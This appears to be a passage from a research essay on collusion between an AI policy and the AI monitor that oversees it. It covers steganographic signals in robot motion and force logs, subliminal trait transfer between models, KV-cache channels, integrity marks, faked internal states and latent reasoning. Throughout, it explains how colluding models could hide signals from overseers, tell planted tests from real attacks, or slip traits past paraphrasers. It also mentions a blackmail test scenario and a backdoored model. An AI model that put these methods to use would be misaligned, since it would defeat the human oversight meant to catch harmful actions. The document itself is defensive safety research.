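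A planner would likewise preserve any signal in the choices it accepts from the policy. If a robot has to clear five objects from a table, the policy can choose among 120 orders, so its choice can carry 6.9 bits. To remove this signal, the planner would have to choose the order itself, at random where the order doesn't matter.

Replanning hides more safety evidence than smoothing does. A planner that avoids people will keep the arm well clear of a worker's hand, even if the policy's path almost touched it. It will also use an ordinary grip where the policy specified a crushing one. If the monitor reviews the replanned motion but the robot executes the policy's original, the monitor has approved a different motion from the one the robot makes.

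The robot should therefore follow the new path. This is practical for carrying a box across a room, and *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) covers replanning under the safety rules for robots that work beside people. It is much harder for inserting a plug or scrubbing a pan, because those tasks depend on fine movement and pressure. It also doesn't help a monitor that reviews recordings, because the robot has already moved by then.

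Having the robot execute the new path also prevents the monitor from seeing the original movement on camera. A developer can keep an original document from the monitor by altering only the monitor's copy, but a robot that follows its original path does so in front of every camera in the room. If the monitor has access to one of those cameras for some other job, it can read the signal there. The view doesn't have to be good. In tests by Amir and colleagues, their one-signal method still worked in two of the tasks when a fifth of the frames were missing, and detection suffered only when the viewing angle was off by more than about 60 degrees in both directions.

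### Showing only goals, contacts and forces

Redaction avoids the mismatch between copy and original because the monitor sees true measurements of what the robot did, only fewer of them. Wang, Xu and Huang (2026), in *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration*, tested something similar, though not to prevent collusion. They tested three models on short simulated clips of a robot near a person. In one condition, the models saw images from cameras on the robot's arm and the person's head, and in another they saw only an overhead map with the paths drawn in. The models had to warn of coming collisions and, in a separate task, recognise collisions that were happening.

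| Model | False alarms on near misses, cameras / map | F1 score for collisions with the person, cameras / map |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 77% / 34% | 61.5 / 39.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64% / 28% | 50.0 / 33.0 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 34% / 6% | 53.7 / 12.9 |

With the map, the models raised fewer false alarms but became much worse at recognising that the robot was hitting someone. Newer models may do better with the camera pictures, but a map of positions doesn't show whether two nearby bodies are touching, so it also needs contact-sensor data.

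Sensor data can be better evidence of force than video. In an example from *Visuo-Tactile World Models* (2026), a robot hand around a cup may look the same from a distance whether it is not touching the cup, touching it lightly or gripping it firmly. *Can Visual World Models See Force?* (2026) distinguishes between detecting contact, following changes in force and recovering the amount of force. A monitor needs to know the amount to recognise a dangerous grip.

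But the policy could also put its wobble into a continuous force log, and even the time of a single contact, recorded to a hundredth of a second within a minute, can hold more than 12 bits. The log can be reduced to a form, like the loan summaries, and its fields could be based on the safety rules for robots that work beside people. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* describes two kinds of limit, a minimum distance that lets the robot stop in time and a maximum force for each region of the body. Nobody has tried such a form on a robot, but one with eight possible goals, four bands for the closest approach to a person and three for the greatest force would have 96 combinations, which keeps it just under the 6.6-bit limit.

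The form has to include the closest approach because a near miss involves no contact or force. The developer should also set the boundaries between bands at the safety limits. If all safe grips fall into one band, the policy can't signal by gripping a cup slightly harder than necessary.

Even a complete form of this kind would miss some dangers. If a robot carried a kitchen knife past someone with the point towards them, but kept a permitted distance and touched no one, the form would have the same entries as if the robot had carried a spoon.

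## Traits passed between models that share a base

The hidden signals in the loan summaries, recordings and robot movements were inside the items the monitor had to judge. A policy can also influence a monitor much earlier, if the developer trains the monitor on text that the policy wrote. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found that a language model trained on another model's text can pick up that model's preferences, even when the text is unrelated to them. *Nature* published the work in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

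If a fondness for owls can pass between models this way, a bias in favour of the policy might too. That bias would give the monitor a motive to collude, which rewriting, redaction and planted attacks do not address.

### Preferences in number sequences

Cloud and colleagues gave a model, the *teacher*, a system prompt (instructions that come before every conversation) telling it to love owls. They asked the teacher to continue random sequences of numbers and discarded every reply that contained anything other than numbers. Then they trained a fresh copy of the same model, the *student*, on the remaining sequences, without the owl prompt, and asked for its favourite animal in many wordings.

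According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), student models trained on a teacher model's numbers named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time. Students trained on numbers from a teacher with no favourite named the same animal or tree 12% of the time, so the difference must come from the teacher's preference.

Preferences also passed through program code. Students trained on a misaligned teacher's numbers gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Students trained on such a teacher's written reasoning about mathematical problems also gave harmful answers, even though the researchers kept only reasoning that was harmless and reached the correct answer. Students of well-behaved teachers stayed well behaved.

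The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed GPT-4.1 nano students but not Qwen2.5 students. The effect was also absent between most of the different GPT models tested. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were an exception, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint (a saved state of a model's weights). If the numbers had contained a reference to owls that models in general could recognise, Qwen2.5 should have been able to detect it.

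### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues proved that a single small enough training step on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher, if both started from the same weights. The argument is short in the simplest case, where training reduces the squared difference between the two models' outputs. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by a small amount *d*. On any given input, its output then differs from the student's by about *Jd*, where *J* is a table of how strongly each weight affects each output. With a small step size *η*, the training step changes the student's weights by

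*s* = *η* *J*ᵀ*J* *d*.

The overlap between this change and the teacher's own change is

*d* · *s* = *η* |*Jd*|²,

which can't be negative. Nothing in the calculation depends on what the input is about, so numbers will do as well as essays on owls. If the student starts from other weights, it has a different table *J*, and the gap between the two outputs includes everything else that separates the models. The overlap can then have either sign.

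This explains less than it seems to. Real training takes hundreds of larger steps. In the owl experiment, the teacher and student differed only in their prompts, so they started with identical weights and *d* was zero.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation that covers teachers given a trait by a prompt. It relies on a *steering vector*, a list of numbers added to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in some direction. The researchers measured how a prompt to love cats shifted the model's activity on average, and used that shift as the vector. Adding it to a teacher without the prompt was enough for a student to pick up the preference from numbers the teacher generated. Subtracting it from a teacher with the prompt stopped nearly all of the transfer.

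Training then shifted the student's own activity in a similar direction. Undoing that shift removed more than half of the student's preference, so the vector explains much of the effect, but not all of it.

The account also explains how a love of cats can pass through numbers. The vector makes the model talk about cats and slightly changes which numbers it picks, in ways that depend on accidents of its weights. Filtering removes the mentions of cats but not the changes in the numbers. A student can learn to reproduce those numbers by acquiring the vector, which also gives it the love of cats. In a different model, the vector for cats has different side effects on numbers. When Blank and colleagues steered OLMo with its own vectors, it became worse at predicting numbers written by a Qwen teacher with the same traits.

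When the researchers steered the model towards raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, the animal never became its favourite, and those preferences didn't pass through training either. A monitor's tendency to be lenient towards the policy could presumably pass this way only if it corresponded to a direction inside the model that steering can use, and nobody knows whether it does.

### The paraphraser leaves traces of its own

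*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) showed that having a model paraphrase training data to remove the teacher's influence can backfire. The researchers told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on other subjects, such as how microscopes work. Another model scored each paraphrase for faithfulness from 0 to 1, and the researchers kept only those that scored above 0.95 and contained no words connected with the animal. They then trained a fresh GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the paraphrases and compared it with one trained on paraphrases from a teacher with no favourite animal.

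The preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points and the preference for eagles by 11.1. Elephants and wolves gained between 2 and 3 points, and owls gained 3.6, which could be due to chance. For dolphins and eagles, the researchers also tried sentences hostile to the animal, such as one calling dolphins "vicious bullies". When a dolphin-loving teacher faithfully paraphrased these sentences, its student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. The equivalent rise for eagles was 12.8 points.

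Small changes in meaning are an unlikely explanation, because a second judge rejected only about 2% of the accepted paraphrases. The researchers also read flagged paraphrases and found no systematic drift. However, they did not have people check faithfulness more broadly, and the experiment covered only one model.

A paraphrase replaces the writer's traces with those of the paraphraser. If a developer uses a copy of the policy to paraphrase the training data for a monitor built on the same base, the policy's traits may reach the monitor even if every paraphrase is perfect. The monitor would be much less likely to absorb traces from a paraphraser in another model family.

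Changing the paraphraser doesn't fully solve the problem. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that preferences can cross between model families in ordinary text, and that having a different model rewrite the text did not reliably stop them. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) later attributed this to faint traces of meaning. That explanation would fit the slanted loan summaries, whose signal survived because the rewriter had to keep the meaning.

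### Reading is not training

All of these students changed because training altered their weights, whereas most monitors only read what the policy produces. Cloud and colleagues also looked for the traits without training anything, by asking language models to classify the data and by putting the data in a model's prompt for it to learn from. Neither method reliably revealed the trait, and the researchers saw no sign of it when they inspected many examples themselves.

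A monitor is thus unlikely to absorb the policy's traits from the incidental wording of a single report. However, a well-chosen input can shift a model's preference. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Zur and colleagues in which putting the number 087 in a model's prompt could make it favour owls. The model already associated that number with owls, so the result provides little evidence about ordinary reports.

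The students also acquired a preference, but a monitor could share the policy's preferences without being able to recognise which items the policy produced. The transfer of backdoors, which Amjith and colleagues also mention, is closer to what collusion needs. A backdoor is a trained reaction to a particular trigger. If the policy had learned the trigger and the monitor had acquired the reaction, the trigger would work as a signal between them.

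### When a monitor is exposed

The risk is greatest for a monitor that starts from the policy's base and then learns to imitate thousands of the policy's outputs. A developer might well build such a monitor to save money, by training a small version of the model on explanations and verdicts that the large version wrote. A monitor from the same base that never trains on the policy's outputs has the base's traits but none that the policy acquired afterwards.

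The students in these experiments learned to write what the teacher had written. The results don't apply directly to a monitor that learns to predict human verdicts on the policy's transcripts, because it is imitating people rather than the policy.

The training method can greatly affect how strongly a trait transfers. Feng and colleagues trained students on about 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that favoured cats. The student named cats as its favourite 3% of the time when they adjusted all the weights, and 87% of the time when they trained only a very small add-on to the weights, a common way to save computing power. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) had earlier attributed the whole effect to such add-ons, but Feng and colleagues also found strong transfer when adjusting all the weights, once they used 500,000 sequences.

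They also found that penalties meant to keep a model close to its original state often strengthened the transfer. In contrast, *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026) reports that a penalty on changes in the model's predictions, strongest early in training, weakened it. Averaged over five models, the penalty cut the rise in how often students chose the teacher's favourite animal from 3.0 to 0.2 percentage points when they trained on number sequences, and from 3.3 to 0.85 when they trained on mathematical reasoning. The students kept nearly all of their improvement in mathematics. Paraphrasing the prompts in the training data worked less consistently, as might be expected, since it left the teacher's answers unchanged.

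The results may disagree partly because the penalties restrain different things. Most of the penalties that Feng and colleagues tried act on the weights. But one of theirs also restrained predictions, in a different kind of training, and it too strengthened the transfer. Developers can't assume that a training method is safe because it seems cautious.

A model may also acquire a trait that appears mainly under certain prompts. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model, under its standard system prompt, on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves. In the best case, the trained model named wolves in 50.4% of answers with that prompt but only 12.9% without it, compared with 8.9% before training. A monitor might therefore show little of an acquired trait when its instructions differ from those used in training.

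That protection is weaker than it looks, because the familiar phrase can have the same effect in a user message as in the system prompt. The monitor receives the policy's report in a user message, and the report might contain the phrase. Rewriting the report before the monitor reads it would help by breaking up the phrase.

### Traits that reach pictures

What a monitor learns from text can affect how it handles images. Amjith and colleagues trained student copies of Qwen3-VL, which processes text and images, only on numbers. In 53 of 56 students, the internal representation of unrelated images moved towards the teacher's favourite subject. When a student whose teacher favoured cats interpreted prompts for an image generator, "My favorite cute creature." produced cats 8.9 percentage points more often. Colours and art styles barely changed. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026)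 reports that preferences for animals and faces can pass through numbers from an unrelated visual task.

A student model can apparently pick up a topic from its teacher without the teacher's attitude towards it. Students of a teacher that hated cats named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of a teacher that loved cats and 8% for the original model. The teacher's attitude did make a difference for the colour crimson, which students named as a favourite in 65% of answers when the teacher loved it and 3% when the teacher hated it.

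A monitor that absorbed a policy's preoccupation with some kind of action might therefore become either more lenient or stricter towards such actions.

### A monitor from another family

The obvious precaution is to build the monitor on a different base model. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small models that differ in known ways to measure how much this helps. They trained many student models on number sequences under various settings and counted how many ended up with a stronger preference than every comparable control student.

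| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
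| Pythia and OLMo, different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

Traits can evidently pass between models that don't share a base, contrary to the original claim, but the transfer is usually much weaker. One exception was a student with different starting weights and data order, which gained 61 points. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models tended to need so much training that the student's general command of language suffered.

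These figures apply to a student that learns from the teacher's finished text. In another common method, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next word. Tang and colleagues found transfer with this method in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and in 13 of the 30 the teacher transmitted more than one that shared the student's base. Some of this transfer was hardly hidden, since the probabilities included those for the animal's name. In one test between two sizes of Pythia, almost nothing transferred after the researchers removed animal names from the training signal. Even so, a developer who trains a monitor on the policy's probabilities should expect little protection from choosing a monitor from a different model family.

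Brand names are a poor guide to which models share a base. Failed transfers between some GPT models suggest that they may have separate origins, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o probably share one. The *Nature* version also extends the effect to "behaviourally matched" base models, so traits might pass between the policy and another company's model if that company had trained its model heavily on the policy's outputs. A developer needs to know the history of the weights and the training data.

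None of these experiments tested monitors, so the drawbacks of using a monitor from another model family have to be inferred. The developer's own model may be the best one for monitoring, in which case an outside monitor will miss some attacks that an in-house one would catch. Using a competitor's model may also mean sending it confidential code and trusting a company whose training the developer can't inspect. A developer could instead train a second base from new random weights. This keeps everything in-house but repeats the most expensive part of building a model, and the new base may still share the policy's blind spots if it learns from the same data.

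Despite these drawbacks, a monitor with a different training history is less likely to miss the same faults as the policy. If the monitor never trains on the policy's outputs, this is probably a better reason to choose one with a different history than preventing collusion is. The choice is easier for the paraphraser. Restating a text takes less ability than judging it, so a somewhat weaker model from another family may be good enough.

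### Finding a trait nobody has named

A developer who suspects that the monitor loves owls can ask it about owls, but an unknown trait is harder to find. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method for finding one. The teacher writes several sets of data for different tasks, and the developer trains a separate copy of the same base on each. A trait that affects everything the teacher writes should change the weights by a similar amount every time, whereas the skills differ from task to task.

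Suppose three such copies change as follows along two directions, one for a trait and one for a skill:

| | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Mean | Variance | Mean ÷ variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.02 | 50 |
| Skill | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2.67 | 1.1 |

The average weight change mostly reflects skill. The trait's effect is small but varies little, so dividing by the variance makes it stand out. The developer doesn't know the skill and trait directions in advance, so the method divides in all directions at once by multiplying the average weight change by the inverse of the covariance matrix.

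Egan and colleagues tried this on Qwen2.5-7B with ten tasks, including number sequences, code and news summaries. They calculated the direction from nine tasks and subtracted it from the student trained on the tenth. In the cases they tested, subtracting it at some strength removed the animal preference and left performance on the task intact. Amplifying the direction made the student mention the animal when answering unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France, so the developer can discover the trait without guessing it first.

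Other methods need less training. Amjith and colleagues identified the trait of nearly every student by translating only that student's weight change into words. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that the weight changes such data would produce correlate with the teacher's steering vector, so a developer might be able to check data before using it.

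A developer could use Egan and colleagues' method even if the real monitor comes from another model family, by training throwaway copies of the policy's base model on the policy's outputs to see what traits the policy passes on. But the calculation produces a direction whether or not there is a trait. The experiments also covered only animal preferences that the teacher had in every task, and Egan and colleagues leave to future work any traits that appear only under certain conditions.

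Leniency towards a partner would be such a trait. A monitor that had it could answer questions about France or its favourite animal just as an honest monitor would. To detect the leniency, the developer would have to amplify the direction, show the monitor bad actions, and check whether it starts approving ones it used to report.

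## Models that exchange internal states instead of text

Developers could also let a monitor read the policy's internal states, the numbers it computes while producing its output. Exchanging states is faster than writing text, and the states can contain information that the text leaves out. But a state is a long list of numbers, so people can't simply read what one model passes to another.

Most research on exchanging internal states concerns teams of cooperating models, in which one model might plan and another solve. None of these studies tested a policy and a monitor. They show what information internal states can carry, but we can only infer how models might use them to collude.

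### Handing over the cache

A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, passes each token of a text through a stack of layers. Each layer computes two vectors for the token, a *key* and a *value*. When a later token arrives, the layer computes a third vector, the *query*, and compares it with all the earlier keys. It then averages the earlier values, giving more weight to those whose keys match the query. This step is called attention. The earlier keys and values stay the same as the text grows, so the model stores them in a *key-value cache* instead of recomputing them.

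A second copy of the model can use this cache and continue as if it had read the text itself. Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) built LatentMAS on this principle in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*. Four copies of one model act as planner, critic, refiner and solver. The planner reads the problem and reasons for up to 80 steps without writing text, feeding the vector from its last layer back in as the next input. A program then places the planner's cache in front of the critic's, layer by layer. The critic and the refiner work the same way, and only the solver writes text. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes a later system with the same arrangement of identical models.

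The models usually have to be identical because a cache can be used only with the weights that produced it. If two models have different numbers of layers or different vector sizes, the cache doesn't fit. Even when it fits, the same number can mean something different in each model. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) compared the caches of two Qwen3 models of different sizes and found them far apart. They then trained a small network to translate one into the other. The translated caches fell within the range of the receiving model's own caches, though they covered only part of it.

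A monitor that reads raw caches therefore has to be a copy or close relative of the policy, and such monitors are also the most likely to pick up the policy's traits in training. A developer who wants any other kind of monitor has to train a translator for the caches.

### Storage and usable capacity

A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 16.6 bits (log₂ 100,000). A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits, almost 4,000 times as much. Llama 3.1 8B, which uses vectors of this size, also caches about a million bits of keys and values for every token it reads.

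A model can't use all of that storage to receive messages, because many different vectors have the same effect on it and many others disrupt its output. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much it can use. For each text, they searched for a single input vector that would make an unchanged model reproduce the text. Llama 3.1 8B could reproduce up to 1,568 tokens with at least 99% accuracy when given the correct preceding tokens at each step. Because a language model can predict much of a text without the vector, they also measured how much the vector reduced the model's uncertainty about the text. The reduction was about 4,870 bits, or 7% of the storage.

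In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) required the model to reproduce the text perfectly on its own and got about 4,390 bits. They also found that such vectors disrupt the model's other work. When they put one in front of questions from a commonsense benchmark, Llama's accuracy fell from 62% to 41%, although the full question was still in the input. Finding a vector also takes a long search using the receiver's weights, which a policy could hardly run during a task.

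These limits offer little protection against collusion, because the 6.6-bit limit is less than 1/600 of the information Llama could use from one vector. They do matter to someone who wants to send a whole book in a few vectors.

### Swapping caches between problems

When a team of models scores better by exchanging caches, the gain may come from the extra computation rather than the caches' content. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, August 2026) tested this by giving the receiver a cache from a different problem.

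In the first test, the receiver needed facts that only the sender had. The sender saw a list that paired four made-up names with four made-up words. The receiver saw only a question naming one of the words and had to pick the matching name. The table shows how often the receiver was right over 1,500 answers; guessing would be right 25% of the time. A blank cache has the usual size but contains only zeros.

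| System | Right cache | Cache with irrelevant facts | Another problem's cache | Blank cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS, two copies of Qwen3-8B | 100% | 24% | 11% | 2% |
| KVComm, which passes on 11 of 36 layers | 32% | 24% | 23% | 24% |
| Cache-to-Cache, Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3-8B | 23% | 21% | 23% | 6% |

With LatentMAS, the receiver clearly read the sender's facts. When given the cache from another problem, it did worse than guessing because it relied on that cache too, and about 64% of its answers matched the other problem's list. With Cache-to-Cache, the test detected no private facts passing through the translator, at least in the released version.

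The second test used ordinary benchmarks, which the receiver could solve alone. On school mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B scored 93.68% with either the right or the wrong cache. On medical questions, a blank cache lowered its score by 14.7 points, while a wrong one lowered it by only 0.4. For all three sizes of Qwen3, the difference between right and wrong caches did not exceed 2.8 points, the average gain over exchanging text that LatentMAS's developers had reported.

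Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, ran a smaller swap test and found larger effects. Qwen3-4B gained 15 points on difficult mathematics problems when it received messages, and 8.3 of those points remained when the messages came from other problems. On the school problems, the right content added 5.2 points, but receiving any message at all lowered the score by 6.2 points. The school result comes from 100 problems. Cheng and colleagues ran 500 problems five times with the same model and benchmark, and found that the right content added 1.5 points.

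The test with private facts is the relevant one for collusion, because the policy knows whether an attack is real and the monitor can't work that out alone. The results on ordinary benchmarks are therefore no reassurance. However, the sender's facts were written openly in its prompt, so the test shows that private knowledge can pass through a cache, but not that partners could hide it from an overseer.

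### Whether a vector has a paraphrase

If a state comes from text, the developer can paraphrase the text and run the model on the paraphrase to get a new state. Keeping the old state would preserve any mark in the wording. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different texts lead to different internal states in transformer language models, and gives a method for recovering the exact text from those states. The state made from a report that uses "employment" therefore differs from the state made from a report that uses "job".

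Paraphrasing the vector itself is much harder. Tarasov and colleagues found that vectors which made a model reproduce the same text equally well could be nearly at right angles to each other. A policy could therefore signal by choosing among such vectors, much as it could by choosing among synonyms. But a developer can't safely replace one with another, because two vectors that produce the same text may have quite different effects when a monitor uses them to judge a program, and there is no list of which ones are equivalent for that purpose.

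Anthropic's Natural Language Autoencoder is the closest thing to a paraphraser for vectors. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, one module turns an internal vector into a plain-English description, and a second rebuilds the vector from that description. Anthropic uses the autoencoder to audit models. A developer could in principle have another model paraphrase the description before the second module rebuilds the vector.

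This would have two weaknesses. Training rewards the two modules for matching the original vector, so it also rewards them for preserving a policy's mark, perhaps in details of the wording. The rebuilt vector also can't contain anything that the paraphrased description left out, so the developer could just as well show the monitor the description.

### Removing information from a cache

Deleting a token's entries from a cache doesn't redact that token well, because later tokens' entries above the first layer already reflect it. In an experiment by Fu and colleagues, a model answered 58.4% of questions correctly on its own and 63.4% when it first read some worked examples. When they deleted the examples' entries after the model had read both the examples and the question, it still answered 62.3% correctly, so the entries for the question had preserved nearly four fifths of the benefit.

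If a policy's report contains a comment meant for its partner, the developer should delete the comment from the text and compute a new cache from the remaining text.

Withholding layers removes far more. In the swap test, each correct answer was one of four options and so worth 2 bits. With KVComm's 11 layers, accuracy was 32%, which leaves about 0.02 bits by the same formula as for the robots' messages. But withholding layers would also deprive an honest monitor of the evidence.

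In *LCGuard*, Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) tried to remove only selected information from shared caches. This is the closest thing to redaction for caches, though its purpose is privacy. They trained two networks against each other: one to recover an agent's private input from the caches, and the other to alter the caches so that this attack would fail while the team could still do its task. The table gives the results for four copies of Qwen3-4B on a privacy benchmark, scored from 0 to 1.

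| Protection | Success of recovery attacks | Task accuracy | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.871 | 0.720 | 0.780 |
| Training agents to respect privacy (PrivAct) | 0.845 | 0.700 | 0.612 |
| Random noise (ADAPT) | 0.332 | 0.420 | 0.285 |
| LCGuard | 0.216 | 0.710 | 0.710 |

LCGuard cut successful attacks by three quarters. It lowered accuracy by only one point, but helpfulness fell by seven. Adding noise reduced performance much more and prevented fewer attacks.

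For Llama-8B and Qwen3-8B, the published scores for helpfulness and attack success are identical to three decimals on two different benchmarks, for every method. Real measurements are unlikely to agree so closely, so the exact figures call for some caution. In a separate comparison, the protection weakened against a stronger attacker, with attack success rising from 0.285 for a small network to 0.365 for a larger one. Even the larger network had only four layers, whereas a colluding monitor would be a full language model.

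For collusion, the bigger obstacle is that LCGuard's training needs examples of the information it should remove, and the developer doesn't know what signal the partners use. The developer does know which items are planted, so could train LCGuard to remove whatever distinguishes real items from planted ones. Nobody has tried this. It would probably remove accidental differences, but a signal that the policy uses only in real attacks would never appear in the training data.

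### Integrity marks

When models exchange caches, an intruder could alter one in transit. *KVMARK* (Beheshti and Xu, 2026) introduces a hidden mark that reveals such tampering. The sender makes tiny changes to the cache's keys and values in a pattern that depends on a secret key and the input. A checking program that has the secret key then looks for the pattern. In the main test, it verified all 1,500 handovers and raised no false alarms. Accuracy on the school mathematics problems was 92.4% with the mark and 92.0% without it.

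A valid mark shows that the cache came from the expected sender and that nobody changed it, but not that the sender is honest. A colluding policy can put its signal into the cache before the program adds the mark, and the integrity check then confirms that the signal arrived intact. Beheshti and Xu acknowledge that their system only partly addresses an agent that uses its own key to mark corrupted output.

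KVMARK is also the best evidence that a cache can hold a hidden signal. Nine statistical analyses run without the key all failed to reveal the mark. A detector that finds every mark and raises fewer than one false alarm in a hundred provides more than 6.6 bits of evidence, so a partner with such a detector would know which attacks were real. But a program, not the models, wrote and read the mark, as with the keyed robot movements.

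### Fabricating an internal state

Anyone who writes well can invent a record of a bad action to show a text monitor. Inventing an internal state is harder because the model's weights and input determine every number in the cache, apart from small rounding differences. A monitor that is a copy of the policy might be able to repeat the calculation and detect a state that doesn't match.

The method of Nikolaou and colleagues would provide another check, since a made-up state would generally match no text. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) points out that a state can have only one correct text and that the difficulty is computing it efficiently. Nobody has shown that a monitor could do this without tools, but one with tools might.

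Crudely faked caches fail even without such a check. When Cheng and colleagues filled caches with random numbers that had the right average and spread in every layer, Qwen3-8B answered almost none of the benchmark questions correctly.

A developer could instead alter a real cache. Beheshti and Xu describe an earlier attack, DiffMean, that averages the difference between caches from normal runs and from runs in which someone had misled the model. Adding this difference to a clean cache has much the same effect as misleading the model, and 92% of the effect carried over to new problems. A developer could use this method to make a clean cache look incriminating, but the altered cache would no longer match what the model computes from the text.

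Letting the policy compute the fake state is safer. The developer could write a report of a bad action and have a copy of the policy read it as if the copy had written it. The state would then be consistent with the text. But a model's last layer also contains its prediction of the next token, so the state would show that the policy had not expected to write those words.

The most convincing state would come from a policy that really misbehaved in a staged situation, but even that state can reveal that the situation was staged. According to The Decoder, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 in a scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer who planned to shut it down. The model refused, and its written reasoning never mentioned that this might be a test, but the descriptions of its internal states included "safety evaluation context". Such signs of recognition appeared in more than 5%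 of cases in 10 of 16 evaluations, while in most of the 16 the written reasoning hardly ever mentioned a test. A monitor that reads internal states could use these signs to learn that an item is fake, even when the text contains none.

If only real caches carried integrity marks, the marks would give the monitor another way to distinguish them from fakes. In KVMARK, the developer can mark the fakes too, using the master key from which all the agents' keys are derived.

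### What is lost by going through text

Because all three measures work much better on text, the simplest defence is to make the policy write its messages as text, though this can make the system slower and less accurate. Fu and colleagues report that exchanging caches was about 3 to 5% more accurate than exchanging text, and 2.5 times as fast. Zou and colleagues report that LatentMAS was at least four times as fast as a team that exchanged text, and generated 71 to 84% less text. LatentMAS's average gain in accuracy was small, and the text version had scored higher on several of the tasks that Cheng and colleagues audited.

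Most of the time that models lose by exchanging text goes into writing it. In one measurement by Fu and colleagues, an exchange of text between two small models took 1,596 milliseconds. The sender spent 1,312 of those writing, and the receiver spent only 32 reading. A policy that produces a program or a report has to write it anyway, so a developer saves very little time by giving the monitor a cache of it instead of the text.

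A monitor that receives only text loses no information if it is a copy of the policy and reads everything the policy read and wrote, because it will compute the same cache itself. Text loses information only when the policy has reasoned without words. The developer must then either spend compute on written reasoning or let the monitor judge the work without it.

Text leaves out thoughts that a policy never writes down, and an honest monitor could use those thoughts. A separate program can search the policy's internal states for warning signs and send the monitor a short result. Suppose the program checks for three warning signs, such as signs of deception, and reports each on a four-step scale. The monitor then receives one of 64 combinations, which is 6 bits and just under the 6.6-bit limit. The result is the same kind of form as in the loan example.

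### Models that don't work like today's transformers

The choice of architecture matters little when the monitor sees only the final output. A report is text whatever kind of model wrote it, so developers can still paraphrase it, reduce it to a fixed form or mix it with planted attacks. Architecture matters more when the monitor also reads the model's internal states.

| Kind of model | What a monitor could read besides the output | How the developer could limit it |
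|---|---|---|
| Transformer that reasons in text | Written reasoning and the cache | Paraphrase the text and compute a new cache |
| Model that reasons in vectors | Vectors that correspond to no written text | Translate them into text, or report only a few scores |
| Recurrent or state-space model | One running state of fixed size | Rewrite the text and run the model again |
| Diffusion language model | Unfinished drafts and the vectors behind them | Withhold both and paraphrase the final text |

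#### Reasoning in vectors

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, about 100 in the largest models according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*. When a problem needs more steps than that, the model writes down an intermediate result and reads it back in. Some newer models, such as the planner in LatentMAS, feed an internal vector, instead of text, back to the first layer. In September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model with a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) recounts that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt responded that, if true, this might be the worst development for AI safety so far.

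A monitor that sees only the output of such a model has no written reasoning to check. The measures against collusion still work on the output, but an honest monitor has less evidence to use.

The monitor can read the reasoning only if someone first translates it into text. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that a simple linear map could turn the vectors back into written reasoning steps with high fidelity in models of up to 8 billion parameters. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes an experiment by Ramjee on a model with a planted backdoor. A probe, which is a small program that looks for a pattern in the vectors, detected misaligned reasoning even when the output appeared harmless.

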